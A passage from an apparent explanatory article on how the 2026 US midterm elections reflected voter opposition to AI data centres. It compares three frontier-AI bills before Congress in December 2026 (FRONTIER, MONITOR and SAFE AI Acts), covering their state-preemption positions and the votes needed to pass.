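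Hashim therefore seems right about who won, but the 56% is better evidence of what voters now expect from the winners. Buchanan's own results support this. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Local ballot measures are the best evidence that some people cared, because voters decided directly on data centres. Opponents won 40 of 41 contests across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A town usually votes on a data centre only after residents have started to complain, so these places weren't a random sample. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their community.

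Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They would probably have gained from the wave without those positions, but as governors they can slow construction whatever the reason they won. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that pauses could affect about 45% of planned data centre expansion.

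### The bills of December 2026

In early December, members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards |
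| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations check it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet federal standards; developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

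None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, a large change from the previous year. The change is clearest in the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July, and Trahan cosponsored it. That version was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking.

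Partisan image is only part of the reason. Democrats have won the power to ask for more, and the summer's security incidents gave them a good argument for it. Preemption was also unpopular with Republican senators, as the 99 to 1 vote in 2025 showed, even when the industry's standing in Washington was near its peak.

All three bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim thinks a strong law could pass within months. On the morning after the election, he expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With that many, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override him. Maloy is the only Republican whose name is on any of the three bills.
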